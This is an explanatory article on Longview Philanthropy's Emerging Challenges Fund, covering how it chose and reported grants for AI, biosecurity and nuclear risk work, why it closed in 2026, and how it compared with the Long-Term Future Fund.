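# Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund as a way to give for AI risk

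## What was the Emerging Challenges Fund, and why did it close?

The Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) was a charitable fund, open to any donor, that paid for work on the risks from advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors, ran it from August 2022 until it closed in 2026. According to Longview's closure notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026), more than 2,000 donors gave to the fund over those four years, and it granted more than $3.5 million.

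The ECF pooled money from many donors, and grantmakers at Longview decided where it went. Donors gave up the choice of individual charities, but they did not have to study each charity's budget and track record or guess whether someone else would fund the same project anyway. Longview Philanthropy (2025) also argued in *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* that the fund could act quickly, because staff already had the money and could respond to an urgent opportunity within days.

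The fund focused on global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on a worldwide scale, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, or the loss of human control over powerful AI systems. Founders Pledge, a charity that runs another fund in this field, says such catastrophes could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. Outsiders find it hard to give well in this field. Much of the work is new, its effects are difficult to trace, and experts often disagree about whether a particular grant does good or harm, as Townsend (2023) noted in *Evaluation report*, an assessment of the ECF.

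Two organisations were behind the fund, Longview and Giving What We Can (GWWC). Longview, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors free of charge because other donors cover its running costs. One of those donors is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of work on AI risk, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024) records a grant of about $15.2 million for those costs. GWWC promotes effective giving and is best known for a pledge to donate at least 10% of one's income. It also assesses charity evaluators and runs the donation platform through which people gave to the ECF.

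### From the Longtermism Fund to the Emerging Challenges Fund

The idea for the fund came from GWWC. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an older public fund, was known for small grants to individuals and new projects, many of them hard to appreciate without knowing the field. GWWC's staff wanted an option for donors who would rather support larger organisations whose work was easier to understand. Townsend, a GWWC researcher who helped set up the fund, recalled that GWWC asked Longview to choose the grants because of Longview's reputation and because it shared the fund's goals. GWWC still wrote to donors and published the grant reports.

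The two organisations launched it on 11 August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority of our time. Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, expected the idea to become much more mainstream and wanted to give newcomers something simple to do about it. They were thinking particularly of the coming publication of *What We Owe The Future*, a book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can. GWWC's *August Newsletter 2022* (2022) announced the fund and the book together.

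In their best case, the fund would become like GiveWell, a charity evaluator that by then directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year and had attracted more than a hundred thousand donors. The fund never came close. GiveWell granted $418 million in 2025 alone, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), while the ECF granted roughly a hundredth of that in its whole life.

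The fund also moved more slowly than its founders had planned. They had intended to make grants about once a quarter. The first report, Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), came out in December 2022, when 295 donors had given just over $175,000. Giving What We Can promised further reports roughly every six months. The second, Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023), came out in August 2023 and included an apology for being two months late. Longview later settled on annual reports.

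In November 2023 the fund took its new name, and Longview took over its communications from GWWC. GWWC had begun to assess grantmakers, including this one, and would have found it hard to be impartial about a fund whose reports it wrote. On 28 November it told past donors about the handover and assured them that the grantmaking would not materially change. At launch, the fund's stated scope had included promoting longtermist ideas as well as reducing catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can's later fund page, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, instead describes the focus as "global security risks from emerging technologies", which donors can support without holding a view about the distant future.

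### How Longview chose a grant

Much of the work behind the ECF's grants came from Longview's existing search for projects to recommend to its major donors. According to Giving What We Can, Longview first looked for the most cost-effective opportunities anywhere in its field, then chose ECF grants from those within the fund's scope.

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes the general procedure for choosing grants. Staff start with a longlist of projects from the in-house team and a network of outside experts. For the most promising, they ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, which premises the case depends on, how competent the key people are, why the project might fail or do damage, and what would happen if Longview recommended nothing. In a second stage, they resolve the remaining questions, set the budget and write down concrete predictions. A project goes forward only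 if at least two members of the team regard it as exceptional. The written recommendation must include the strongest case against the grant.

Longview does due diligence after approving a grant. It looks at the recipient's governance, confirms its registration with the relevant regulator and asks about any big organisational changes ahead. Staff then check in with the grantee at intervals and consider, among other things, whether they would make the same grant again. A renewal requires a fresh investigation.

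That is Longview's own description, but Townsend could check it against some of the internal files. In the cases he saw, he could follow the theory of change, meaning the steps by which the money should reduce a risk. Outside advisers were directly involved in many decisions. For one technical ECF grant, which another funder had referred to Longview, staff consulted two independent experts and the project's previous funder. The predictions turned out to be optional, and some investigations lacked them.

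Townsend also found that Longview used no single measure of a grant's benefit and no fixed threshold for funding. Staff roughly ranked projects and funded from the top, while considering whether to save the money for later or pass an opportunity to another funder. Longview argued that it made few enough grants to keep track of them all, and that building and updating a formal metric would take time away from finding and checking projects. This is reasonable for a handful of grants a year, but it leaves outsiders with no threshold for judging any one grant.

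For the ECF, Longview sometimes relied on its own reading of another funder's evaluation instead of doing a full investigation. The size of a grant depended on how much the fund held and how much the organisation needed. From the first round, the fund spread its money across AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk, on the grounds that even expert grantmakers were unsure where the next dollar would do the most good. Giving What We Can left open the possibility of dropping this policy if one cause proved persistently better than the others.

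Everyone at Longview contributed to the fund's research, but only a few people were fund managers. At the end there were four: Simran Dhaliwal, Longview's chief executive and a former Goldman Sachs analyst; Carl Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel, who run its nuclear weapons work; and Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist who investigates AI grants. In a comment on the announcement the day the fund launched, Nuño Sempere noted that none of the managers then listed seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity, and that AI grants can be hard to evaluate. Townsend answered that specialists elsewhere, including at Open Philanthropy, would heavily inform grants in those areas. By 2026 one of the four managers worked on AI, but none had biosecurity as a main field.

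Organisations could not apply to the fund at launch. Townsend and colleagues said they would review this within the first year, but the fund appears never to have held an open call. Projects instead reached it through Longview's own research and contacts, or through a referral from another funder. In its November 2025 appeal, Longview did mention requests for proposals as one thing that pooled funding makes possible. Media Rights Agenda's *Longview Philanthropy Opens Applications for Digital Minds Research, AI Ethics Grants* describes an open call in another Longview programme, for work on the possible sentience and moral status of AI systems.

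### The two further tests

If a project met Longview's general criteria, Longview then asked two questions specific to the ECF. The first was whether the case for the project was legible, meaning that Longview could make it in public and donors without specialist knowledge could follow it. The second was whether the organisation would benefit from having many donors instead of one.

The strictness of the tests changed over the years. In 2022 the founders joined them with "and/or", so passing one could be enough. By its 2024 report, Longview Philanthropy preferred projects that passed both. In November 2025 it said that grantees "must have" legibility and that they passed the second test "often, though not always".

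It was also the more contested of the two. Sempere suspected that the best opportunities might be projects too odd or too technical to explain to the public. Another commenter, Linch, replied that this drawback was smaller than it looked, because a skilled grantmaker would recognise a good but obscure project and forward it to a funder with no such requirement. Caleb, of EA Funds, added that obscure projects already had good options in the LTFF and in a grants programme financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, though the second option disappeared when FTX went bankrupt three months later. Townsend admitted at the time that he might share Sempere's intuition about some of the LTFF's smaller grants, but in his 2023 evaluation he wrote that he no longer did. Linch's answer seems right, but it shows only that obscure projects need not go unfunded. A donor who thought those projects were a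 better use of money still had reason to give elsewhere.

The reason for the second test is independence. A group that advises governments on how to regulate AI companies is easier to dismiss if all of its money comes from one billionaire or from the industry. Longview's model case came in 2024, when more than half of the fund's allocation went to civil society organisations invited to help draft the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act. Their purpose was easy to explain, they needed to remain credibly independent of any single interest group, and they needed the money fast. However, a pooled fund can provide only partial independence. The money came from many people, but one team chose the recipients, and Open Philanthropy helped pay that team's running costs.

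### The closure

Longview announced the closure on the fund's web page, in an undated notice that was online by mid-July 2026. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) mentions an "announcement post" that gives Longview's reasoning. That post is probably the same notice.

Longview Philanthropy wrote that it closed the fund because running a public fund well across several causes takes sustained time and attention, and Longview's comparative advantage lies in advising major donors. It called the decision difficult, and did not cite a shortage of donations or of projects worth funding.

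The figures fit this explanation. In its November 2025 appeal, Longview Philanthropy said it had directed over $50 million that year, while 2,171 donors had contributed $1.5 million through the ECF. The ECF brought in about 3% as much as Longview directed in total, but it needed public reports and grants that strangers could understand. Donors of more than $100,000 had access to private funds. Reports on those funds went only to these donors, so the funds could support confidential or riskier projects. All four of the ECF's managers had other jobs at Longview.

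The fund's breadth may also have contributed to its closure, although Longview does not say this explicitly. Longview now describes its grantmaking as two programmes, one for AI and one for nuclear weapons policy. Biosecurity, the ECF's third cause, has no programme of its own, so a fund covering all three no longer matched how the staff were organised.

Donors had little warning that the fund would close. In November 2025, Longview was still asking the public to give and planning to spend the money on projects it would investigate in 2026. Within eight months, it had posted the closure notice.

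Longview set 30 September 2026 as the cut-off for the final grant round. Donations already in progress counted if GWWC received them by that date. GWWC took the fund off its platform and promised to contact people with recurring donations. GWWC's own catastrophic risks fund continued to pass the ECF a share of the money it received before October. The last grants were due in late 2026, and Longview said it planned to publish a final grant report later in the year.

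## What did the fund pay for?

The fund's itemised grants up to the end of 2024 total about $2.2 million. A little over half of that money went to projects on AI alone, and most of the rest went to biosecurity, nuclear weapons policy and groups working across several risks. The fund made six more grants in 2025. Giving What We Can listed the grants up to August 2023, and Longview listed the later ones when it released its 2024 report.

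| Round | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Risk area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $70,000 | Graduate students, researchers and infrastructure | AI |
| | SecureBio | $60,000 | Scientists, an air sanitisation trial, a policy unit | Biosecurity |
| | Rethink Priorities | $30,000 | Research on existential risks and priorities | General longtermist research |
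| | Council on Strategic Risks | $15,000 | Policy work and fellowships | Nuclear |
| August 2023 | ARC Evals (now METR) | $220,000* | Staff, and possibly computing, for testing AI models | AI |
| | Harvard University | $110,000* | Computing and junior researchers for interpretability | AI |
| | Nuclear Threat Initiative | $100,000 | Workshop on discouraging state bioweapons programmes | Biosecurity |
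| | Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | $80,000 | A director of research and administration | Biosecurity |
| | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $52,000* | Workshops on paths to nuclear war | Nuclear |
| Later in 2023 | FAR.AI | $100,000 | Research on weaknesses in AI systems | AI |
| | Blueprint Biosecurity | $50,000* | Research on germicidal light | Biosecurity |
| | Brown University and Oregon Research Institute | $20,000* | Work on bias in nuclear decisions | Nuclear |
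| 2024 | Six EU civil society organisations | $733,000 | Helping to draft the AI Act's Code of Practice | AI |
| | Council on Strategic Risks | $210,000 | Promoting non-nuclear deterrence | Nuclear |
| | Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Placing technical experts in government | Several |
| | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Policy advice | AI and biosecurity |
| | Pacific Forum | $50,000* | Unofficial US–China dialogues | International security |
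| 2025 | Six grants | See below | AI policy and research | AI, partly overlapping with other risks |

An asterisk marks a project that also received money from another Longview fund or from one of Longview's partners.

### How much went to AI

Work on AI received 40% of the first round ($70,000 of $175,000) and 59% of the second ($330,000 of $562,000). The three grants from later in 2023 totaled $170,000, of which FAR.AI received $100,000, again 59%.

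The AI share for 2024 depends on what counts as AI work. The Code of Practice grants alone made up 57% of that year's $1.29 million. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience advised on both AI and biosecurity, and the Horizon and Pacific Forum projects may also have dealt partly with AI. Counting all three in full would raise the share to 84%.

Over the whole period to the end of 2024, between 56% and 72% of the money went to AI. Someone who gave to the ECF only because they were concerned about AI was also paying for a good deal of work on pandemics and nuclear war.

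In 2022 the fund deliberately spread its money across three causes. By 2025 it was close to being an AI fund, and it supported work on nuclear and biological risks mainly where they overlapped with AI. Longview Philanthropy described the six grants from 2025 by theme, and every theme involved AI. The policy grantees worked on the governance of advanced AI in the US and Europe, which included training people for government and arranging US–China discussions on AI and arms control. The research grantees studied what AI systems can do, whether they could help someone misuse biology, and how rapid progress might affect society.

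The kind of AI work the fund supported also changed. Up to the end of 2023, all $500,000 of its AI money went to technical research and testing. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, trains researchers in alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. The Harvard grant supported Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. They aim to locate specific concepts and facts within a neural network, according to a copy of Longview's old fund page on Granted AI, a grants search site.

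In 2024 the clearly AI-related money went to policy instead. This fits the fund's preference for groups that benefit from having many donors. A university laboratory has less need for them, since it can usually accept one large donor without losing credibility.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, but many of those duties are broad. The Code of Practice gives the companies a detailed way to comply, so its wording mattered a lot. The EU invited companies, academics and civil society organisations to comment during the drafting.

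A large AI company could assign lawyers and policy staff to this work, but a small charity had to find money for the staff time before the drafting ended. Longview called its grants "Emergency Support". The ECF already held the donations, so Longview did not first have to persuade a wealthy donor that a technical European document was worth their attention.

The groups' independence mattered especially here because the Code would apply to AI companies. With ECF money, the groups could show that many ordinary donors funded them.

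Longview Philanthropy listed a single sum of $733,000 for the six organisations. That averages about $122,000 each, perhaps enough for one or two policy specialists for a year. The fund bet more than half of a year's money on one drafting process in one jurisdiction.

The process that the ECF paid these groups to join produced the Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

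It is much harder to say what the six groups changed. Hundreds of participants contributed to the drafting, and some probably asked for the same things as these groups. To credit the grants with a particular safeguard, we would need to know that a funded group argued for it, that the drafters listened, and that nobody else would have got it into the text. The 2024 announcement came too early to include such evidence and described only the purpose of the grants.

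### ARC Evals, now METR

The $220,000 for ARC Evals was the largest amount listed for any single organisation. ARC Evals began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and later became Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). It tests whether advanced AI models have abilities that could lead to a catastrophe.

Giving What We Can described the approach as having two steps. Before a company releases a new large-scale system, someone assesses whether it is capable of potentially catastrophic actions. If it is, the company must give strong guarantees that the system will not carry them out. ARC Evals worked mainly on the first step. By August 2023, it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test GPT-4 and Claude for certain dangerous capabilities before their release.

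Longview had two reasons for the grant, this early progress and the group's plan for contributing to AI governance. Testing is useful to governance because a rule such as "do not release a dangerous model" means little if nobody can tell which models are dangerous. But a test helps only if the company or a regulator acts on a bad result, which was largely outside ARC Evals's control.

Longview expected the money to go mainly to staff, and possibly to computing, depending on how much ARC Evals raised elsewhere. The grant therefore helped pay for a growing team and cannot be matched to a particular experiment. In its 2024 summary, Longview described the result as "Automated AI evaluations", which presumably means that METR developed tests that could run with less human supervision. That would be valuable, since testing every new model by hand takes a lot of skilled labour, but it is unclear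 from the phrase how many tests METR automated or whether any company changed a release because of them.

The grant was also small relative to what ARC Evals needed. According to Giving What We Can, the organisation had room for funding "on the order of millions of dollars" over the following 18 months. The grant covered 11% of that need if it was $2 million, and about 4% if it was $5 million. Yet it took up 39% of the August 2023 round and 30% of all the fund's grants to that date. Even when the ECF concentrated its money, it could not be the main supporter of a fast-growing AI organisation. METR also received money from elsewhere on Longview's recommendation, and other funders might have covered the ECF's share if the ECF had not.

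### The results Longview reported

Longview Philanthropy summed up the result of each of its eight 2023 grants in one line. These are the funder's own descriptions of its successes, and it claims much more for some grants than for others.

The most specific description is perhaps the one for FAR.AI, which "found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI". This probably refers to its work on programs that play the board game Go better than any human but can still lose to an opponent trained to exploit their weaknesses. The result is useful for AI safety because it suggests that a system can perform very well on average and still be unreliable. Longview says the Harvard researchers investigated the "beliefs and guardrails" of large language models, but doesn't say what they found.

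Longview credited Blueprint Biosecurity with starting Project AIR, a plan for far-UVC. Far-UVC is a type of ultraviolet light that inactivates germs in the air and on surfaces and appears to be safe for people. The original grant was to commission research into how well the light reduces transmission and how safe it is, so a plan for the technology is a plausible next step.

The Carnegie result is less flattering, which makes it more believable. Carnegie had planned to bring experts together to estimate how likely different paths to nuclear war were and identify the policies most likely to reduce the danger. Longview reported that the project "revealed escalation risks are highly uncertain". Policymakers may benefit from knowing this, but it does not sound like the common understanding the project was meant to develop.

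Two of the claims are hard to take literally. Longview wrote that the $20,000 project at Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute "protected nuclear decisions from bias". Research might help officials recognise their biases, but showing that it had protected actual decisions would take far more evidence. Longview also said that the Nuclear Threat Initiative "shaped the Biological Weapons Convention", the treaty that bans such weapons. The $100,000 grant was for a workshop and a list of recommendations. These may well have informed discussions about the treaty, but "shaped" could mean that they changed policy or only that a meeting was well attended.

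The reported result of the grant to the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics was that it had supplemented research funding, which describes the grant rather than its effect. The centre had difficulty paying for administrative staff because governments and foundations usually restricted their money to direct research. Longview thought that a director of research and administration would make all of the centre's work more effective. That is a sensible reason to fund the post, but the benefit is spread so thinly across other people's projects that it would be hard to measure.

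### The total, the donors and the reports

The itemised grants come to $175,000 for 2022, $732,000 for 2023 and $1,293,000 for 2024, or $2.2 million altogether. Longview Philanthropy's closure notice gives a total of more than $3.5 million, so the 2025 grants and any made in 2026 before the notice would have to add up to at least $1.3 million. That is plausible, since Longview reported $1.5 million in donations for 2025. The final round, due in late 2026, would add to the total.

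Joint funding makes little difference to this sum. Longview marked six of the listed projects as jointly funded, so some amounts may include money from outside the ECF. But for three of these, METR, Harvard and Carnegie, the amounts match those that Giving What We Can earlier reported as grants from the fund itself. The other three add up to only $120,000.

Giving What We Can counted 295 donors in December 2022, who had given about $590 each on average. By August 2023, 598 donors had given more than $750,000, an average of about $1,250 each. The fund had by then allocated about $737,000, almost everything it had received.

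Longview Philanthropy reported 2,171 donors for 2025, who gave an average of about $690 each. This average is less certain because 2,171 may have been a running total rather than the number who gave that year. The later closure notice listed "more than 2,000" donors over the fund's whole life. Either way, the fund raised about twice as much in 2025 as in its first year.

Grants and reports came less often than the founders had intended. Giving What We Can attributed part of the August 2023 report's delay to problems paying out the grants. The copy of the fund page on Granted AI also lists a report for December 2023. That makes three reported rounds in the fund's first 16 months, compared with about five under the planned quarterly schedule. Longview then reported once a year, for 2024 and 2025.

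The December 2022 and August 2023 reports explained why Longview liked each project and how the recipient would spend the money but, as Townsend pointed out, left out the case against funding it. The 2024 report was more useful in one respect, because it added updates on what recipients of the 2023 grants had done, though not on the four grants from December 2022.

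## How well were the grants chosen, and how did the fund compare with the Long-Term Future Fund?

The main outside evidence on how well Longview chose the ECF's grants is an assessment that GWWC published in November 2023. GWWC judged Longview's process sound and recommended the fund. It assessed the LTFF at the same time and found no good reason to prefer one fund to the other. However, the investigation was short, and GWWC had helped create the ECF.

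### What GWWC looked at

Before its 2023 evaluations, GWWC asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluators they might start to rely on after a good review, and six named Longview.

*Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) explains that GWWC lowered its bar for recommending an evaluator. It had first asked whether the evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities, but outside reviewers objected that nobody could claim to meet that standard. GWWC settled on asking whether it knew of a clearly better option among those it had evaluated. In the field of catastrophic risks it had evaluated only the ECF and the LTFF, so its finding that no clearly better alternative existed is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

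According to Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the researchers spent only about ten researcher-days on each organisation. Planning, internal discussion and correspondence took up much of that time.

GWWC also saw only part of Longview's reasoning. For several ECF grants, Longview shared almost the full internal case. For the others, GWWC saw what Longview had told donors, which generally covered fewer considerations. Longview also shared some or all of the reasoning behind six of its other grants and investigations, along with its internal forms and an annotated list of its advisers. It had removed some sensitive details.

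Townsend and his colleague Sjir Hoeijmakers had some grantmaking experience in this field but no deep knowledge of the subjects. When they examined a technical ECF grant, they could follow the reasoning and found no obvious gaps, but they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. They consulted outside reviewers only at the end.

GWWC also had a conflict of interest, because it was evaluating a fund that it had initiated. It kept writing the fund's reports until partway through the evaluation, and both GWWC and Longview were projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Townsend disclosed all of this prominently, but GWWC was still not a neutral judge. For example, it counted it in the ECF's favour that the fund's goals closely matched its own, but such a match was to be expected because GWWC had designed the fund.

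### What GWWC praised and faulted

Longview's network impressed Townsend most. It was larger than he had expected, and Longview used it actively, sometimes helping to set up a new organisation when it saw a gap. He also liked how staff weighed the evidence. Their internal files usually set out the case against a grant and explained why staff found it weaker than the case for it.

One older grant, from outside the ECF, shows the process at its best. Several funders wanted to support the same organisation, so each might have held back in the hope that another would pay. Longview explicitly calculated what share it should fund to avoid this. It also considered why the organisation might fail to repeat its past success, and made specific forecasts. Townsend checked the forecasts against public information and found that the organisation had done at least as well as Longview predicted. However,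 the file contained nothing negative about the people involved, which was a weakness.

Other files had less detail, and in at least one, Longview barely discussed how large the grant should be. Townsend could not tell how much of the variation came from the investigations themselves and how much from what Longview had chosen to share. He did not think the variation was necessarily a fault, because bigger grants tended to have longer write-ups.

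Townsend also found that Longview checked its forecasts only when it considered renewing a grant. This seems a more serious weakness than his mild wording suggests, because results in this field are slow and hard to measure, and checking old predictions is one of the few ways to tell whether a grantmaker has good judgement. Longview also had no fixed funding threshold, though Townsend came to accept its reasons.

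In the files Townsend saw, Longview's staff had almost always considered the downsides, but the public reports left them out. He put much of the blame for this on GWWC and urged Longview to be more even-handed.

The assessment is decent evidence that Longview reasoned carefully about the grants it made. It is much weaker evidence about the grants' results, or about whether Longview turned down the right projects, because Townsend saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then decided not to fund.

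No later assessment replaced this one. Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) covered two evaluators in global health and wellbeing and listed the ECF and the LTFF among the next priorities. In 2026, Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators in catastrophic risks, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready. By then the ECF and the LTFF were closing.

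GWWC therefore based its recommendation on the 2023 work until the end, although the fund granted most of its money later, including the EU Code of Practice grants.

### Whose project does a donation pay for?

A donation is fungible if it leads another funder to give less to the same project and spend the money elsewhere. At the launch, Townsend and colleagues told donors to expect this in many cases.

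Suppose a research group needs $1 million and a large funder would otherwise cover all of it. If the ECF gives the group $200,000, the large funder pays the other $800,000 and spends the $200,000 it saved on the next-best project on its list. The research group has $1 million either way, so the ECF's donors have in effect funded the other project, which they may never have heard of.

In practice, nobody knows for certain whether the other funder will cut back. If p is the chance that it offsets the gift, then:

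effect = p × (value of that funder's next grant) + (1 − p) × (value of this grant)

If a donor values the ECF's $200,000 grant at 10 points and the large funder's next $200,000 grant at 8, and thinks there is a 75% chance of an offset, the expected effect of the gift is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 10, or 8.5 points. Fungibility reduces the effect by only 1.5 points. But a donor who sees no value in the large funder's next grant can expect only 2.5 points from the same gift.

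The formula is a simplification, because a large funder might offset only part of the gift or keep the savings for several years. If it does not cut back at all, the group ends up with $1.2 million, and the ECF's money pays for whatever the group would do with an extra $200,000, which may be less valuable than the work it had planned to do first.

The fund's main reply was that the money its grants freed up for other funders still does good. A donor who broadly agrees with those funders would welcome their next grant nearly as much as the one the ECF made. Townsend and colleagues warned that people who did not share the values of Open Philanthropy or of Longview's other donors might not want to give. The reply is fair, but it was hard for donors to act on. Giving What We Can's page for the fund, *Longview Philanthropy*, suggested looking through past grants by Open Philanthropy and Longview,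 but added that many of Longview's recommendations were not public.

Fungibility also affected GWWC's assessment. Donations to the ECF might in effect pay for Longview's other grants, so Townsend looked at those too. He became confident that Longview was in touch with other funders and coordinated sensibly with them. But his evidence was mostly indirect, such as references in the files to jointly agreed grant sizes, and he cautioned that he had not checked detailed examples.

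The fund's other important reply was that some organisations, such as those that helped draft the EU Code of Practice, need many donors to show their independence. For them, $200,000 from the ECF is worth more than $200,000 from one large foundation, even if their total funding stays the same. The formula leaves this benefit out, so it would have to be added, but only for some grants.

Townsend and colleagues also pointed out that good projects were going unfunded. The Future Fund, a large funder backed by FTX, had accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round. If new donations increased the total amount available, funders could go further down their lists. This is true, but the formula already includes this effect, since the extra money pays for the projects that funders would otherwise have just missed.

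Finally, they expected the problem to shrink as the fund grew and could afford to search for its own projects. The fund never grew that much, but its grants may still have become less fungible. According to Longview, five of the eight projects from 2023 also received money from another Longview fund or a partner, compared with one of the five entries for 2024. By then Longview was using the ECF to look for gaps that other donors "cannot or will not fill". Joint funding is only a rough sign of fungibility, though, because another funder might have paid for a project that the ECF supported alone.

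### The ECF and the LTFF compared

The LTFF was the obvious alternative for a small donor worried about AI risk. EA Funds had run it since 2017, and it was much more active than the ECF.

| | ECF | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Share going to AI | 56% to 72% up to the end of 2024 | Higher than the ECF's in 2023; mostly AI in its last years |
| Usual recipients | Larger organisations | Individuals and new or small projects |
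| Number of grants | 22 from December 2022 to the end of 2024 | 141 from May 2023 to March 2024 |
| Average grant | $100,000 | About $38,000 |
| Time spent on each grant | More | Less |
| Process, according to GWWC | Less room for improvement | Thin records and slow replies |
| Public explanations | Short case for each grant, without the case against | Detailed for a few grants, with arguments on both sides |
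| Chance of paying for something otherwise unfunded | Lower | Higher |

The two funds became more similar over time in how much they focused on AI. The LTFF's official remit was broad, but EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes it as having become mostly focused on AI risk. The ECF also shifted toward AI risk.

The two funds still supported very different types of recipient. A report on the LTFF's grants, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), describes a $1,500 grant to Joshua Clymer to rent computer chips for his first technical project in AI safety. He and his co-authors published a paper and a benchmark, and found that models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks often don't follow them on hard ones. The ECF would have been a poor fit for a grant this small, because investigating it and explaining it to the public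 could easily have cost more than the grant itself.

The LTFF's reach left its staff less time for each grant. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, by one of its former managers. The fund became slower and less reliable as it grew. Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of applicants waited more than 29 days for an answer, and some waited much longer. GWWC attributed the LTFF's thin records to the same shortage of staff time.

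The LTFF's process was more systematic in some respects. One of its managers explained in *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?* that they scored each grant from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no effect and a negative score meant harm. Townsend noted that the LTFF also had a defined bar for funding, which the ECF lacked.

The two funds also handled disagreement differently. Longview wanted two strong supporters for a grant, while the LTFF leaned towards funding a project if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. The LTFF's reasoning was that a single enthusiast is more likely to spot a rare success than a group that mildly approves. That is plausible for small, speculative grants, but this approach also makes it easier for one person's mistake to get through.

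The LTFF was more frank with its donors than the ECF. Zhang and colleagues describe a $99,330 grant to a group that maintains websites about AI safety. Two of the managers who studied it closely doubted that it met the fund's bar. Some worried that the group was spreading itself too thin and that its work might give newcomers a poor impression of the field. The managers voted, and the grant went through. The ECF's reports included no comparable account of doubts about a grant.

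But the LTFF was frank about only a few grants. Zhang and colleagues wrote up six of the 141 in detail and warned that these were probably not typical. Thirteen recipients, who received about $530,000 in total, had asked that their grants not be reported publicly. By contrast, the ECF's first two reports gave at least a short explanation of every grant in them. Townsend thought the LTFF gave less information overall but was more even-handed in what it gave.

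The Long-Term Future Fund also told donors more about what extra donations might fund. Its managers published a list of invented but realistic projects that they would narrowly have rejected but might fund with a little more money. When some donors asked for assurance that the fund would not do more harm than good, several managers answered that they could not strongly promise this in such a speculative field.

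GWWC thought the LTFF had the advantage on fungibility. Few large funders were competing to pay one person's stipend for six months, so p in the formula was probably lower. The LTFF's history fits this, because its managers had to raise their funding bar several times as money ran short, until it peaked around September 2023, and they lowered it after donations came in. Individual gifts therefore had a visible effect on which projects got funded. This advantage may have shrunk later. When EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure in 2026, it said other grantmakers had set up large programmes for the same kinds of grants in recent years.

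### Why GWWC split its money equally

Townsend thought the ECF's process was better run and the LTFF was more likely to fund something that nobody else would. Neither point shows which fund did more good per dollar, because a careful process can still produce a grant that another funder would have made, and a project can go unfunded because it is weak.

GWWC concluded that it had no justifiable grounds for ranking either fund above the other. It would have had to compare, for example, a young researcher's stipend with a workshop on nuclear escalation. Evaluators in global health can start from measured effects on illness and death, but no agreed measure existed for these grants, and two generalists with little time could not settle questions that divided the experts.

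GWWC therefore recommended both funds and divided its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. It expected both to have plenty of room for more money, so it saw little risk that its donations would lead either to make much worse grants. If the two funds look equally good, any split is as good as another, and an equal one is at least simple to explain.

GWWC kept to this exactly, although it did not always pay both funds at the same time. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists transfers totalling $619,456, £174,895 and €61,088 to each fund from October 2024 to July 2026. These were large sums for the ECF. The dollar payments between January and October 2025 alone came to about $422,000, or 28% of the $1.5 million in donations that Longview reported for that year. So GWWC's short assessment in 2023 influenced a good deal of money, as well as the choices of donors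 who gave to the ECF directly.

### Did the legibility test rule out the best projects?

GWWC's comparison is also relevant to Nuño Sempere's suspicion that the best projects would fail the ECF's legibility test. Linch Zhang replied that Longview could refer such projects to other funders, which Sempere agreed was a good point.

Zhang was one of the LTFF's managers. Caleb Parikh also sided with the new fund, but he had taken part in some of the planning for it and admitted he was probably biased towards thinking that obscure projects already had good options. According to Townsend, EA Funds had considered starting its own "Legible Longtermism Fund" but lacked the staff.

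In his first answer, Townsend leaned towards Sempere's view on value per dollar, but he was more confident that the ECF would not run out of good projects, even if some of the very best were beyond its reach. He had looked through the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, and judged that much of what they supported was legible enough for the ECF. He also thought legibility could sometimes make a grant more valuable, because some organisations would prefer money from a fund with broad public support.

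He gave up that view in a footnote to the 2023 assessment, explaining that he had formed it when he knew much less about both funds. He did not say which finding had changed his mind. In the same assessment he acknowledged that the legibility requirement could make the ECF less effective, and said the fund was not ideal for donors who expected obscure projects to do more good, so his change of mind does not amount to a verdict for the ECF.

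The case for referrals depends on grantmakers making them, and there is little public evidence of how often they did. Zhang and colleagues mention at least two referrals from the LTFF to other funders in 11 months, during which its managers decided on 825 applications. Longview does not appear to have published how many obscure projects it referred elsewhere.

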